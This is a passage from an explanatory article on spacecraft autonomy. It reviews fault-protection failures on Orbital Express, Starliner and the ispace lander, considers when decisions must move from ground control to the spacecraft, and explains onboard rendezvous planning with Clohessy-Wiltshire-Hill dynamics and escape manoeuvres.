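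The mission is good evidence that a spacecraft can approach and capture a prepared target without human control, but weaker evidence that one can operate for months without human help. Kennedy had nearly 40 controllers, and without them the fault of 11 May would probably have ended the demonstration with two healthy satellites drifting apart.

### Starliner, 2019: the wrong time

In December 2019 Boeing's Starliner capsule flew to orbit without a crew for a planned first docking with the International Space Station. The capsule was to carry out its early manoeuvres at set times on a mission clock, which it copied from its Atlas V rocket. A coding error made it copy the time too early, before the rocket had set its clock for launch. After separating from the rocket, Starliner was therefore at the wrong point in its schedule and did not make the correct manoeuvres.

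This was more a failure of automation than of judgement. Checking the clock against another source, such as the capsule's own record of when it left the rocket, might have exposed the mistake.

Controllers had trouble intervening because radio interference repeatedly disrupted the command link. The capsule never reached the station and landed two days after launch, as The Space Review recounts. Before the landing, engineers reviewed the software for the rest of the flight. They found and corrected a second error, in the sequence for separating the capsule from its service module, which holds most of its thrusters.

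People prevented a fault before it occurred, which onboard fault protection rarely attempts. After the clock error, they had reason to distrust code that had passed its tests. NASA and Boeing's review team later listed 61 corrective actions for the two software errors, including end-to-end simulations with equipment more like the real spacecraft.

### Starliner, 2024: thrusters that switched themselves off

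Starliner first launched with astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024 and approached the station the next day. Wilmore flew by hand for about an hour near the station, according to Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024).

During the approach, fault protection shut down five of the service module's thrusters because they were not performing as the software expected. According to Wilmore's account in Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station*, the flight rules would normally have required the crew to abandon the docking after two thrusters failed, since losing one more could leave the capsule without full control. NASA waived the rules. Two more thrusters then shut down, and Starliner could no longer move forward.

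Controllers in Houston told Wilmore to take his hands off the controls while they reset the thrusters remotely. Two thrusters came back, but then a fifth failed. Wilmore told the Biblical Recorder that he had "no idea what would've happened" if it had failed before the reset. A second reset recovered all but one of the five, and the capsule docked more than an hour late.

Shutting down a suspect thruster is sensible if others can replace it. Five shutdowns, each reasonable on its own, together removed the control the vehicle needed to stay safe. Backing away, the usual remedy, had also become doubtful because the capsule would have needed the same thrusters to leave and return to Earth. In his memoir, quoted by The Space Review, Wilmore recalls thinking, "We must dock, or we probably won't survive."

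NASA's investigators reached a similar judgement and praised the decision to continue in a report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). They judged that another approach or an immediate return to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse and carried a "higher risk to loss of life". Software that strictly followed the abort rule would have sent the capsule away. But the waiver was also risky, and it succeeded partly because the resets worked.

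A better design might have let the onboard software perform those resets. If too few thrusters remained for control, the software could test those it had shut down and accept slightly poor performance from them. Engineers would have to decide beforehand how poor is acceptable, since a damaged thruster could fail again or push unpredictably. People in Houston made that decision during the flight, while the crew's lives were at risk and the spacecraft was close to the station.

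### NASA's investigation of the 2024 flight

NASA released its investigators' report in February 2026 and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of control near the station and the financial damage. No one was hurt. NASA said then that work on the technical root causes was continuing, and that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected them.

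The report's technical findings, reproduced by SpaceQ (2026), list several probable causes for the thruster failures. The oxidiser, which burns the fuel, may have partly vaporised on its way to the thrusters. Teflon valve seals may have swollen out of shape and restricted the flow. The frequent firings commanded by the guidance software may also have contributed. The investigators found that manual flying was not specifically to blame.

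Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that investigators of those flights had often stopped before finding the direct cause, and had either applied a fix or accepted the problem as unexplained. A spacecraft can recover from a fault and fly again with the fault still in it. Orbital Express took the same risk after its unexplained computer failure, but it carried no crew and had moved the work to another computer.

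The investigators also blamed NASA's "hands-off" contract, which had limited the agency's knowledge of how Boeing was developing the capsule. The DART board had criticised a similar arrangement nearly twenty years earlier.

In September 2024 NASA brought Starliner home empty, and it landed by itself in New Mexico. One of the capsule's own thrusters failed to fire during the descent, leaving only one to control it in that direction. According to the report, losing that thruster too would have killed any crew aboard. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025.

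### ispace: a correct reading rejected

On 26 April 2023 a lander built by the Japanese company ispace was descending to the Moon when it passed over the rim of a crater. The ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose just as sharply. The reading was correct, but it differed so much from the expected altitude that the software classed the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude data from then on.

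The rule had a good purpose. Engineers had added it so that a broken sensor could not disrupt the landing, and it amounts to a simple test:

reject the reading if |measured altitude − expected altitude| > limit

A large difference between the sensor reading and the expected value can mean that either one is wrong, but the rule allowed only for a bad sensor. DART's software had handled the same kind of disagreement by doing the opposite and discarding its own estimate. Neither spacecraft had a reliable way to determine which source was wrong.

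The lander otherwise flew its descent as planned. ispace (2023) reports that it slowed to less than 1 metre per second and stood upright, about 5 kilometres above the surface. With the software expecting the ground to be close, it kept sinking slowly until its propellant ran out, and then it fell. The Moon's gravity is 1.62 metres per second squared, so the speed at impact after a fall of 5 kilometres would be:

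speed = √(2 × 1.62 × 5,000) ≈ 127 metres per second

That is about 460 kilometres per hour. The lander had no equivalent of a 120-metre hold point. It could stay up only while it had propellant, and the software was using that propellant to attempt a touchdown that did not happen.

The rejected sensor's later readings could have shown that it was working, because they should have changed steadily as the lander moved, while a broken rangefinder's might freeze or jump about. Software that reconsidered a rejected sensor after, for example, a minute of consistent readings might have recovered the true altitude with propellant to spare. This rule is risky, though, because some faulty sensors are consistently wrong, as Columbia's radar was on STS-32.

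Better rehearsal would have been a simpler safeguard. The team had changed the landing site before the flight, and Digital Trends reports that the preparations did not properly account for the terrain along the new route. Simulations that included the crater's rim would probably have triggered the rejection on Earth.

### Safe, but not yet back at work

Automatic aborts have continued to work. In 2024 ADRAS-J, a Japanese spacecraft operated by Astroscale, was flying around a discarded rocket stage at a distance of 50 metres when its orientation became abnormal. SpaceNews reports that the spacecraft moved away automatically, as designed, a third of the way through the manoeuvre, and that Astroscale continued the inspection. The table compares the failures described above.

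| Mission | What the spacecraft detected | What it did alone | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS-VII, 1997 | Sensor noise, taken for a rapid turn | Switched to thrusters and began to spin | Borrowed antennas and restarted a sensor |
| ETS-VII, 1998 | Trouble caused by faulty thrusters | Broke off its approach | New software that avoided those thrusters |
| Orbital Express, 2007 | Loss of sensor data | Flew to a point 120 metres away | A spare computer and a plan for the return |
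| Starliner, 2019 | No error in its clock | Followed the wrong part of its schedule | A safe landing and a second software fix |
| ispace, 2023 | A sensor fault that did not exist | Descended slowly until its propellant ran out | An explanation after the crash |
| Starliner, 2024 | Five poorly performing thrusters | Shut them down | Two resets and the decision to dock |

In the successful aborts of 1998 and 2007, the spacecraft had somewhere safe to go and the equipment it needed to get there still worked. Starliner was losing that equipment in 2024, and the ispace lander had nowhere to wait. On ETS-VII in 1997 and Starliner in 2019, the software had incorrect information about the situation, which kept it from starting a suitable response.

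The missions could resume because they had resources such as a simulator, a spare computer, some extra propellant and software that engineers could rewrite from the ground, which the designers had provided without knowing how they would be used. Onboard software could do part of the recovery work. Choosing a new combination of thrusters is a calculation, and many spacecraft already switch to a backup computer by themselves. Planning the return of Orbital Express was harder, because the team had to use a sensor beyond its tested range and judge whether the spare computer might fail in the same way.

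Someone also has to decide when a spacecraft is ready to try again after a failure. Kennedy's team waited four weeks after the satellites had rejoined, then let ASTRO separate from NextSat even though the cause of the failure was still unknown. An onboard planner could make that decision by following a rule, but people would first have to decide how much risk to a $300 million mission they would accept for another attempt.

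## When must decisions move from the ground to the spacecraft?

The Orbital Express team could take weeks to decide when to fly again because the two satellites, once rejoined, were in no danger. Some decisions cannot wait for people on Earth. Nesnas and colleagues argue that a spacecraft's situation makes onboard decisions necessary, and not merely useful, when three conditions hold together:

- Something changes, either in the surroundings (a plume erupting from Saturn's moon Enceladus, for example) or in the spacecraft itself, such as a failing part.
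- People cannot predict the change well enough to send suitable commands in advance.
- The spacecraft has to respond before its next exchange with Earth.

If people can predict a change, they can prepare for it. If the spacecraft can safely wait, they can study the problem and reply. The wait includes more than the signal delay, so a decision has to move aboard when:

time left to respond < wait for contact + signal's round trip + time people need to decide

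### A sliding rover, a sampling descent and a long cruise

A rover that starts to slide on a steep slope meets all three conditions. Its grip has changed, nobody foresaw it, and the rover could hit a rock or tip over before a message reached Earth. But only the immediate reaction has to happen aboard. When Perseverance's wheels slipped at a sand ripple in 2022, its software had to stop the rover at once, but the team could take a week to work out how much slip to allow. Applying the test to each decision therefore makes more sense than applying it to a whole mission.

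The same is true of a visit to an asteroid. During the approach, people on Earth can repeatedly measure the spacecraft's path and the asteroid's shape and spin, and improve their estimates. Nesnas and colleagues cite this phase as one that people can manage from the ground. Only the last stage, such as OSIRIS-REx's final descent to Bennu, leaves too little time to consult people on Earth.

Decisions for an orbiter cruising between planets can usually stay on the ground, because gravity makes its path predictable and planners can prepare its commands days or weeks ahead. Faults are harder to predict, but the orbiter can normally stay in safe mode for days without much harm.

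Waiting for instructions from the ground does more harm if the spacecraft has an electric engine, because the engine pushes so gently that it must run for much of the journey. NASA's Dawn probe lost four days of thrust on its way to the dwarf planet Ceres and reached its orbit there 26 days late. Software that found the fault and restarted the engine within hours might have prevented most of that delay. Dawn still reached Ceres, so onboard recovery would have been useful but not essential.

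### The case for keeping control on Earth

Sceptics of spacecraft autonomy have a strong case. A mission to the outer planets can take decades to plan and fly, and if it fails, scientists may not get another chance in their careers. Cassini explored Saturn for 13 years with people on the ground making the important decisions. Even from Neptune, a radio signal takes only about four hours to reach Earth, which is a short wait for the advice of every specialist who worked on the spacecraft. Onboard software may also be least reliable in the most dangerous situations, because those are likely to be ones its programmers did not imagine.

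Earth also has far more computing power. Chien, de la Croix and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Scheduling and Execution to Address Uncertainty for a Planetary Lander*, found that an Intel chip from 2016 was over 1,000 times faster than the type of processor Perseverance uses. Planning software would get only part of the spacecraft processor's time, so it would run several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop. Participants in a 2018 NASA workshop concluded that this processor could not handle the autonomy future missions would need. They also warned that machine-learning software would lack training data for places no spacecraft had studied closely, and that data from Earth might be a poor substitute.

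Nesnas and colleagues call the sceptics' argument reasonable, but say it assumes that people can predict fairly well what their commands will do, and that the spacecraft has enough time, power, bandwidth and radio contact to keep referring decisions to them.

A machine's behavior is much harder to predict once it touches the ground. On Mars, the Spirit rover broke through a hard crust and got stuck in the loose material beneath. Curiosity's wheels sank unexpectedly deep in Hidden Valley. The Phoenix lander scooped up a sample that seemed to congeal, possibly because of sunlight, and stuck to the scoop when the lander tried to deliver it to an instrument.

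These surprises do not refute the sceptics, because all three machines could stand still while people worked on the problem. Ground control becomes unworkable when a mission meets such surprises and cannot get help from Earth.

### A month on Europa

NASA engineers have studied a lander that would face both problems on Jupiter's moon Europa. It would dig a trench at least 10 centimetres deep, collect samples and analyse them for signs of life. Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions*, expect the lander to last no more than 30 days because of Jupiter's radiation and a battery that it cannot recharge. A signal to Earth would take about 45 minutes, and Europa's motion round Jupiter would cut off contact for 42 of every 84 hours.

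A 30-day mission would contain between eight and nine of these 84-hour periods. If the team sent two new plans in each, it would send fewer than 20 in total, compared with the hundreds that Perseverance's team has sent. Under the proposed schedule, the lander would choose a site and dig within the first 84 hours, which leaves time to consult Earth only once beforehand. The Phoenix team used several rounds of consultation to assess possible places to dig.

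Waiting also uses up the battery. Suppose the lander needs 20 watts just to stay warm:

energy used while waiting = 20 watts × 42 hours = 840 watt-hours

That energy then can't be used for digging or sending results. Bowkett, an engineer on the project, told The Debrief that talking to Earth also takes a lot of power, and gave this as a reason the prototype had much more autonomy than existing Mars craft.

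Nobody knows how much energy it takes to dig into Europa's surface, so a plan written on Earth could easily be wrong. Chien and colleagues simulated four ways of running a lander mission there. The first used a fixed plan with no way to recover from failures. The second also used a fixed plan, but people on Earth dealt with failures, much as they do for Mars rovers. In the third, the lander could delay a task or retry it immediately. In the fourth, it could also make a new plan based on its remaining energy and how promising each site looked. The two onboard methods significantly increased the mission's scientific value. This result is plausible, but it depends on the failures and energy use that the developers chose to simulate.

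The lander's autonomy would have limits. Chien and colleagues gave most of the credit for a sample only when its data reached Earth, so the software gained little by digging until the battery died. Wagner and colleagues want people to set the goals and priorities, and to check the lander's decisions instead of making them. People could still tell it to wait for approval at a given step. The developers planned to compare missions in which people were involved in every sample, only the first, or none.

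A relay satellite or a longer-lasting battery would give people more chances to intervene, but would add weight and cost without making the ice easier to predict. The case for onboard decisions is very strong for the short mission that engineers have studied.

### Driving 1,800 kilometres across the Moon

A signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, so operators on Earth can drive rovers there, as Soviet teams did with the Lunokhod rovers in the 1970s. But JPL's *Intrepid Planetary Mission Concept Study Report* (2020) found that a proposed lunar rover called Intrepid would have to do most of its own driving. It would cover 1,800 kilometres in four years, including a spare year, and stop at 133 main research sites and more than 900 minor ones.

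NASA's Deep Space Network could give the Intrepid rover a fast link for eight hours a day, and commercial ground stations could provide a slower one the rest of the time. JPL estimated how fast the rover could drive if a computer on Earth planned each 10-metre step and a person took 60 seconds to approve it. The ranges in the table reflect different picture sizes.

| Who plans the drive | Radio link | Metres per hour |
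|---|---|---|
| Computer on Earth, with human approval | Deep Space Network | 238 to 294 |
| Computer on Earth, with human approval | Commercial stations | 20 to 69 |
| The rover | Either | 1,018 |
| Speed the mission needs, on average | | 500 |

Signal delay explains almost none of the difference. At 238 metres per hour, each step takes about 151 seconds, and the signal's round trip takes only 2.6 seconds of that. The rest is spent driving, sending pictures and waiting for approval.

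JPL's figures for the commercial link may be too pessimistic, because they assume a lower data rate than the study gives elsewhere. But even a perfect link would not be enough. At the rover's top speed of about 1 kilometre per hour, a 10-metre step takes 36 seconds. Adding the 60 seconds for approval gives:

fastest possible speed = 10 metres ÷ 96 seconds ≈ 375 metres per hour

People would also have to approve 180,000 steps to cover the whole route. After the first four weeks, most of the team would work normal office hours, with two people always on duty to monitor the rover. Much of the driving would therefore happen when few people were at work.

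People would still make many decisions. They would map the route from orbital images before the mission, choose the targets at the main sites and review the plan every month. The rover would avoid rocks and small craters, choose targets at the minor stops and place its instruments. If it had a fault it could not handle, it would stop and call for help.

JPL wanted the rover to travel more than 6 kilometres, on average, between faults. A fault every 6 kilometres would mean 300 faults over the route, and if people took a day to clear each one, the delays would use up most of the spare year.

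Intrepid does not strictly need autonomy the way a Europa lander does. A rover on the Moon can usually stop and wait, and people could drive Intrepid if NASA accepted a much shorter route. Nesnas and colleagues likewise distinguish between needs that come from a mission's surroundings and needs that come from its goals. Mission planners can avoid the second kind by setting less ambitious goals, but they have not done so with Intrepid or with two other lunar rover concepts, Endurance and INSPIRE, which according to NASA (2023) also rely on detailed advance planning and autonomy.

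### More satellites than people can watch

Staffing can also be a reason for autonomy closer to Earth. In Durrett's *Autonomy On Orbit*, an article in a magazine published by the satellite technology company Kratos, Phillip Cunio of George Mason University describes the idea of "fan out", the number of machines that one person can supervise:

operators on duty = number of satellites ÷ fan out

With 1,000 satellites and a fan out of 10, a company needs 100 operators on duty. If each operator works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the company must employ about 420 to cover every shift. Raising the fan out to 100 cuts that to 42. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a company with a large constellation has more to gain from autonomy than a space agency with one probe. Cunio points out that a start-up could also take on a mission that needs 10 or 50 satellites if they were as easy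 to run as one.

The savings may be smaller in practice. Cunio suggests employing enough people for the worst case, when the largest number of satellites need attention at short notice. A solar storm, for example, can disturb many satellites at once, and a company that had staffed for an average day would have too few people.

Some work in orbit is also too urgent to leave to people. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, notes that large constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink increasingly rely on automated systems to assess the risk of collisions and avoid them. Hiring more people to watch the satellites would not give them more time to react.

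The economics are less favourable for deep-space missions. Nesnas and colleagues expect autonomy to make them more expensive to operate at first and cheaper once it becomes standard. They see a stronger case for autonomy where several spacecraft must work together, because current ground-based planning does not scale well to large groups.

### Why doing more science is often not enough

Autonomy can also get more work out of the same spacecraft. Nesnas and colleagues cite a study in which a rover was given the goals of a scientific campaign instead of a detailed sequence of activities. It needed 80% fewer sols to finish and surveyed 267% more locations per week. Perseverance's onboard planner brings a much smaller gain, a little over 10%, but the planner has been shown to work on Mars.

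Such gains have rarely persuaded mission managers. Nesnas and colleagues write that higher productivity often "does not fare well against a perceived increase in risk".

A simple calculation makes this caution look excessive. Suppose autonomy increases a mission's scientific output by a fraction g but adds a probability p of losing the mission before it produces anything. If the mission would otherwise be certain to succeed, autonomy increases the expected output when:

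(1 − p) × (1 + g) > 1

For a gain of 10%, this is true as long as p is below about 9%. Few managers would accept a 9% risk of losing a spacecraft in exchange for 10% more data, and they would have good reasons to refuse. The calculation treats extra data as being as valuable as the results that justified the mission. It also describes an average over many missions, while a manager usually has only one.

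Managers also have to guess at p, and if they guess too high, they will reject software worth having. They may also overlook the risks of relying on Earth, such as losing time, as Dawn did when its engine stopped. Nesnas and colleagues add that some staff worry about losing their jobs or their control over the spacecraft.

### What the European Space Agency is moving aboard

Under European Space Agency (ESA) plans, control moves aboard spacecraft one task at a time. Massimo Casasco, who leads an ESA section responsible for guidance, navigation and control (GNC), described the plans in May 2026. *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA* (Casasco, 2026) covers missions with very different needs.

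Ramses, a spacecraft that ESA plans to send to the asteroid Apophis, has the most urgent need for onboard decisions. Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth in April 2029, and Ramses will arrive shortly before. Ground controllers will operate the spacecraft for its first week there while they check its systems. After that, it will have to navigate and point itself, because it will manoeuvre too often for people to plan each move. As with Intrepid, signal delay is not the main difficulty, since a radio signal will take only about a tenth of a second to travel between Earth and Apophis at its closest.

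| Mission | What the spacecraft would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hera, to a pair of asteroids | Keep its instruments on target and correct small errors in its path | Command the main manoeuvres |
| Ramses, to Apophis | Navigate and steer near the asteroid | Control its first week there |
| Argonaut, to the Moon | Navigate during landing and avoid hazards | Supply its starting position and prepare alternative landing manoeuvres |
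| EnVision, to Venus | Manage its passes through the atmosphere for about a week | Set the permitted range of heights |

The Hera spacecraft is on its way to study the effects of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test. Its software can adjust commanded manoeuvres using the spacecraft's own measurements of its position. The team can also schedule manoeuvres with a planned size of zero, which the software replaces with a correction if the spacecraft has drifted off course. People keep control of the overall path, and the spacecraft corrects errors that they could not have known about when they planned it.

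EnVision, which will orbit Venus, may use autonomy to reduce work on the ground. It will lower its orbit by aerobraking, dipping repeatedly into the upper atmosphere so that drag slows it down. If it goes too deep it may overheat, and if it stays too high the process takes longer. The density of the atmosphere varies, so people have to keep checking and correcting the path. ESA's Trace Gas Orbiter needed a lot of this work at Mars, even with some onboard automation. Studies for EnVision found that onboard software could manage the process for 7 to 9 days at a time and save propellant or shorten the aerobraking.

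ESA is being more cautious with Argonaut, its planned Moon lander. The priority is a basic ability to divert to a safer spot, using manoeuvres that people have prepared. Later landers might choose a diversion by weighing the hazards they detect against their remaining resources and any faults.

In all these plans, people choose the mission's destination and purpose, and the spacecraft does more of the steering. ESA has made less progress with software that decides what a spacecraft should do next, as Perseverance's planner does within limits. Casasco describes European work on such planning as still immature. ESA's technology programme for 2026 to 2028 includes a project to combine planning software with collision warnings and fault handling during rendezvous, partly so that people can watch each spacecraft less closely.

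## How could a spacecraft choose a safe manoeuvre in real time?

The Perseverance rover's onboard planner decides when to do each task, and the rover can stand still if something goes wrong. A chaser near another spacecraft has to decide where to go, and in most positions it drifts as soon as its thrusters stop. Mission designers usually plan its route in advance on Earth. In *Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Safe and Efficient Spacecraft Proximity Operations*, Starek (2016) describes how designers of routes for the International Space Station choose waypoints from experience, join them with coasting arcs, and have the spacecraft hold at certain points until controllers approve the next leg. These routes have proved safe, but even a small change to the mission can mean redesigning one from the start. The straight final approach also wastes propellant, because the thrusters must keep correcting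 the drift.

Onboard software that chose the route would have to predict that drift and compare possible routes within seconds. It would also have to plan an escape route in case a thruster failed halfway.

### What counts as a safe route

Starek, Schmerling and colleagues (2016), in *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics*, look for the cheapest set of burns that takes a chaser from its present position to a goal near its target. They measure the cost by adding up the sizes of the burns:

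cost = |Δv₁| + |Δv₂| + … + |Δv_N|

Each Δv ("delta-v") is the change in velocity that one burn produces, and N is the number of burns, which the software is free to choose. The route must also obey several rules:

- The chaser must stay out of a keep-out zone around the target. In the team's simulations this zone reached 35 metres above and below the target, 50 metres ahead and behind, and 15 metres to each side.
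- It must not block the target's antennas, which point at Earth.
- Its exhaust must not hit the target. The software treats the exhaust from each thruster as a cone 16 metres long.
- From every point on the route, the chaser must have an escape that still works after certain thrusters have failed.

The exhaust rule is difficult to obey because a spacecraft brakes by firing its thrusters towards the object it is approaching. Shuttle crews had this problem with small satellites.

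Obstacles also make the best route harder to compute. Many fast methods for finding the best answer work only on "convex" problems, in which the average of any two acceptable answers is also acceptable. Finding a route around an obstacle is not a convex problem, because if a chaser can pass safely to the left or right of its target, the average of those two routes goes through the target.

### Why a chaser drifts

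Engineers commonly predict the drift with the Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill equations, which describe motion near a target in a circular orbit:

ẍ − 3n²x − 2nẏ = Fx ÷ m

ÿ + 2nẋ = Fy ÷ m

z̈ + n²z = Fz ÷ m

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the chaser's height above the target, y is its distance ahead along the orbit, and z is its distance to one side of the orbital plane.
- One dot over a letter means a velocity, and two dots mean an acceleration.
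- Fx, Fy and Fz are the thruster forces in the three directions, and m is the chaser's mass.
- n is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, in radians per second. It equals √(μ ÷ r³), where μ measures the strength of the Earth's gravity and r is the target's distance from the Earth's centre.

The x and y directions turn with the target as it orbits, so "above" always means away from the Earth. The terms containing 2n come from this turning. They make a chaser that moves upwards start to fall behind, and one that moves forwards start to rise. The term 3n²x pushes a chaser higher if it is already above the target. Sideways motion is simpler, because the chaser swings from one side of the orbital plane to the other and back once per orbit.

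With the thrusters off, the equations have an exact solution. For a chaser that starts directly above the target at height x₀, with no velocity in these turning coordinates, it is:

x = (4 − 3 cos nt) × x₀

y = 6 × (sin nt − nt) × x₀

Here t is the time since the start. After one orbit, nt equals 2π. A chaser that started 10 metres up is back at a height of 10 metres, but its distance along the orbit is:

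y = −12π × 10 ≈ −377 metres

The minus sign means the chaser is behind the target. The simpler rule given earlier for Orbital Express, 3π times the height difference, would give only 94 metres because it assumes a circular orbit. A chaser that keeps pace with the target from 10 metres higher is moving slightly too fast for a circular orbit at that height, so it rises to 70 metres above the target and comes back down. Its average height is 40 metres, and 3π × 40 gives 377 metres again.

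Small changes in the starting speed produce very different paths. The table shows three cases for a chaser 10 metres above a target that circles the Earth in 93 minutes.

| Initial speed, backwards | Path over one orbit |
|---|---|
| None | Climbs to 70 metres and ends 377 metres behind |
| 1.7 centimetres per second | Stays 10 metres up and ends 94 metres behind |
| 2.3 centimetres per second | Circles the target and returns to its starting point |

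Petersen, Caverly and colleagues (2023) note in *Safe and Constrained Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* that mission teams often use closed paths like the last one, because these let a chaser stay near its target using very little fuel.

The equations are approximations that hold if the target's orbit is circular and the two spacecraft are very close together compared with their distance from the Earth's centre. About 79% of satellites have nearly circular orbits, according to Petersen and colleagues. But the equations leave out the bulge at the Earth's equator and air resistance, which can slow one spacecraft more than the other. Their predictions therefore get worse with time, so a planner that uses them may need to limit how far ahead it plans.

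### Growing a tree of routes

Starek and his colleagues borrowed their method from robotics. Their software scatters sample states, each a combination of position and velocity, through the region and tests whether it can link them into a route. This avoids mapping every forbidden state. MIT's entry in a 2007 race for self-driving cars used a related method.

1. **Sample.** The software picks an evenly spread set of states, each consisting of a position and a velocity. The main simulation used 400 for each of five legs of the approach.
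2. **Filter.** It discards any state that breaks a rule or has no working escape.
3. **Connect.** For each pair of states it calculates a transfer with two burns, one to leave the first state and one to match the velocity of the second. It keeps the transfers that cost less than a set limit, such as 0.3 metres per second.
4. **Search.** Starting from the chaser's present state, it builds a tree of routes. It always extends the branch that has cost least so far, and attaches each new state by the cheapest available link. If that link would cross an obstacle or send exhaust onto the target, the software leaves it out.
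5. **Finish.** It stops when the cheapest branch reaches the goal. If it runs out of branches first, it reports that it has found no route.

The software can then smooth the route. It merges the burns where two transfers meet, so a push of 0.2 metres per second forwards and one of 0.15 backwards become a single forward push of 0.05. It also bends the route towards the path that would use the least propellant if there were no obstacles, stopping before the route breaks a rule. After burns are merged, the chaser no longer passes through the exact state for which the software had checked an escape, so the escape needs an extra burn and another check.

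Starek and colleagues proved that the propellant needed for the route approaches the minimum possible as the number of samples grows without limit. The proof gives little guarantee for any particular number of samples. In their simulations, more samples usually produced a route that needed less propellant, but sometimes one that needed more.

### Keeping a way out

A chaser's route is passively safe if the chaser will miss its target even when every thruster stops, and actively safe if the thrusters that still work can always take the chaser somewhere safe. Designers often choose passive safety because they have only one case to check, but it rules out many good routes that a chaser with most of its thrusters still working could leave safely.

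Starek's planner uses active safety and requires an escape to end in a state where the chaser can remain indefinitely. He chose circular orbits that pass entirely above or below the keep-out zone, because a chaser in a circular orbit within the zone's range of heights would eventually drift into it. After a failure, the chaser coasts until it is clear of that range, then makes one burn to enter a circular orbit and drifts until controllers approve another attempt. In an orbit 35 metres below the target, it would pull ahead by about 330 metres per orbit.

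ASTRO's abort on Orbital Express took it to a hold point where it still had to control its position, and it drifted away when it failed to do so. Starek's escape needs no thrusters or sensors after the final burn. The software times that burn to use as little propellant as possible, which improves the chance of a second attempt.

The planner has to check the escape for every combination of failed thrusters up to a chosen number. If the chaser has K thrusters and up to two may fail, the number of cases is:

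cases = 1 + K + K(K − 1) ÷ 2

With 12 thrusters there are 79 cases, and allowing a third failure raises the total to 299. The work stays manageable because the software only checks whether the remaining thrusters can deliver the planned burn in each case, rather than designing a new escape. This check may reject a state from which another escape would have worked.

The method covers thrusters that fail to fire, but not ones that fail to shut off. It also assumes that the chaser has an accurate estimate of its position. DART's navigation estimate was faulty, so any escape route calculated from it would have started from the wrong place. Starek's suggestion that abort routes might easily have prevented the DART collision is therefore doubtful.

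### Doing the slow work on the ground

Computers on Earth can do most of the calculation before the approach begins. They choose the samples, work out the transfers between them and test the escapes. With 400 samples there are about 160,000 possible transfers, counting each direction separately. The results stay valid because a transfer depends on how long it takes, not on when it starts. The spacecraft stores these results and only has to check for obstacles and build the tree, since those steps depend on the situation it finds.

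In the main simulation, a chaser spacecraft approached a satellite modelled on Landsat 7, which photographs the Earth. The smoothed route required a total velocity change of 0.811 metres per second. A route through the same waypoints that ignored the obstacles required 0.641, which is the minimum for any safe route, so the planner's result was within 27% of that minimum. The real propellant use would be higher, equivalent to 1.01 metres per second, because the thrusters point in fixed directions and some of their thrust cancels out.

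Each calculation took one to five seconds on a desktop computer, which was far faster than the computers in most spacecraft. If the planner ran 1,000 times slower on a processor like Perseverance's, a one-second calculation would take about 17 minutes. A chaser closing at 10 centimetres per second would travel 100 metres in that time. More efficient code would help, and Starek and colleagues expect the method to work on spacecraft computers, but they had not tested it on one.

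Starek also simulated thruster failures, running 50 trials at each failure rate, up to a 10% chance that each thruster would fail at each burn. When the planner had prepared escapes, every trial ended at the goal or in a safe orbit, even when more than two thrusters failed. Without prepared escapes, many trials failed. But he counted a trial as failed whenever the remaining thrusters could not make the next burn and the software had no prepared escape. Some of those chasers might have drifted clear, so the comparison may overstate the danger of flying without prepared escapes.

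### Robots on a granite table

Starek also tested a simpler version of the planner on robots at Stanford University. The robots weighed about 32 kilograms each and floated on thin films of air above a polished granite table measuring roughly 2.7 by 3.7 metres. With almost no friction, they moved much as spacecraft do, but only in two dimensions. Each had eight gas thrusters, a spinning wheel for turning and an ordinary laptop.

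In one trial, a robot had to cross the table to a docking position beside another robot. Someone used a string to pull a small floating disc across its path, which temporarily blocked the goal. The robot made a new plan every second, went round the disc and completed its approach in about 44 seconds, but did not physically dock.

The trial showed that the search could run fast enough to respond to a changing scene. This version planned in straight lines, without orbital drift or prepared escapes, so the trial did not test the orbital planner. Six cameras above the table supplied the robots' positions, which made navigation much more accurate than it would be for a chaser in orbit. The planner also did not account for momentum, and the robots overshot their goals. In a second trial, correcting the overshoot took 10 to 15 seconds. Starek acknowledged that the robot would have done worse if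 the disc had been on course to hit it, because its thrusters were too weak for a quick swerve.

### Planning a little way ahead, again and again

The robots on the table used a second method, model predictive control, to follow their routes. The controller plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first part of the plan, measures the result and plans again.

Suppose a chaser plans ten minutes ahead, and a burn meant to give it 0.1 metres per second is 5% too weak. If it follows the original plan to the end, it finishes about 3 metres short. If it replans every minute, the error grows to only 30 centimetres before the next plan starts to correct it, and the software can do this without identifying the cause of the weak burn.

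Planning over a short horizon is risky because a plan covering ten minutes can leave the spacecraft unable to avoid a collision in the eleventh. Engineers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end somewhere safe, such as an orbit that never meets the target. Starek applies the same idea to escape manoeuvres.

The software also has to finish each calculation before the next one is due, so designers usually simplify the problem until it is convex. They might, for example, replace the space around an obstacle with a clear corridor. This works well when the right corridor is obvious. If the chaser has to decide which way to go round a target with antennas and solar panels, a tree search is more likely to find a good route. Starek's robots used a tree search to choose the route and short-horizon control to follow it, and that division therefore makes sense in orbit too.

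### Allowing for errors in navigation and burns

Starek left uncertainty out of his planner and relied on frequent replanning to absorb it. Near a target, small errors grow quickly. If a burn pushes a chaser forwards by 1 millimetre per second too much, the chaser rises into a slightly higher and slower orbit and ends up behind where it should be:

drift after one orbit = 3 × orbital period × speed error = 3 × 5,580 seconds × 0.001 metres per second ≈ 17 metres

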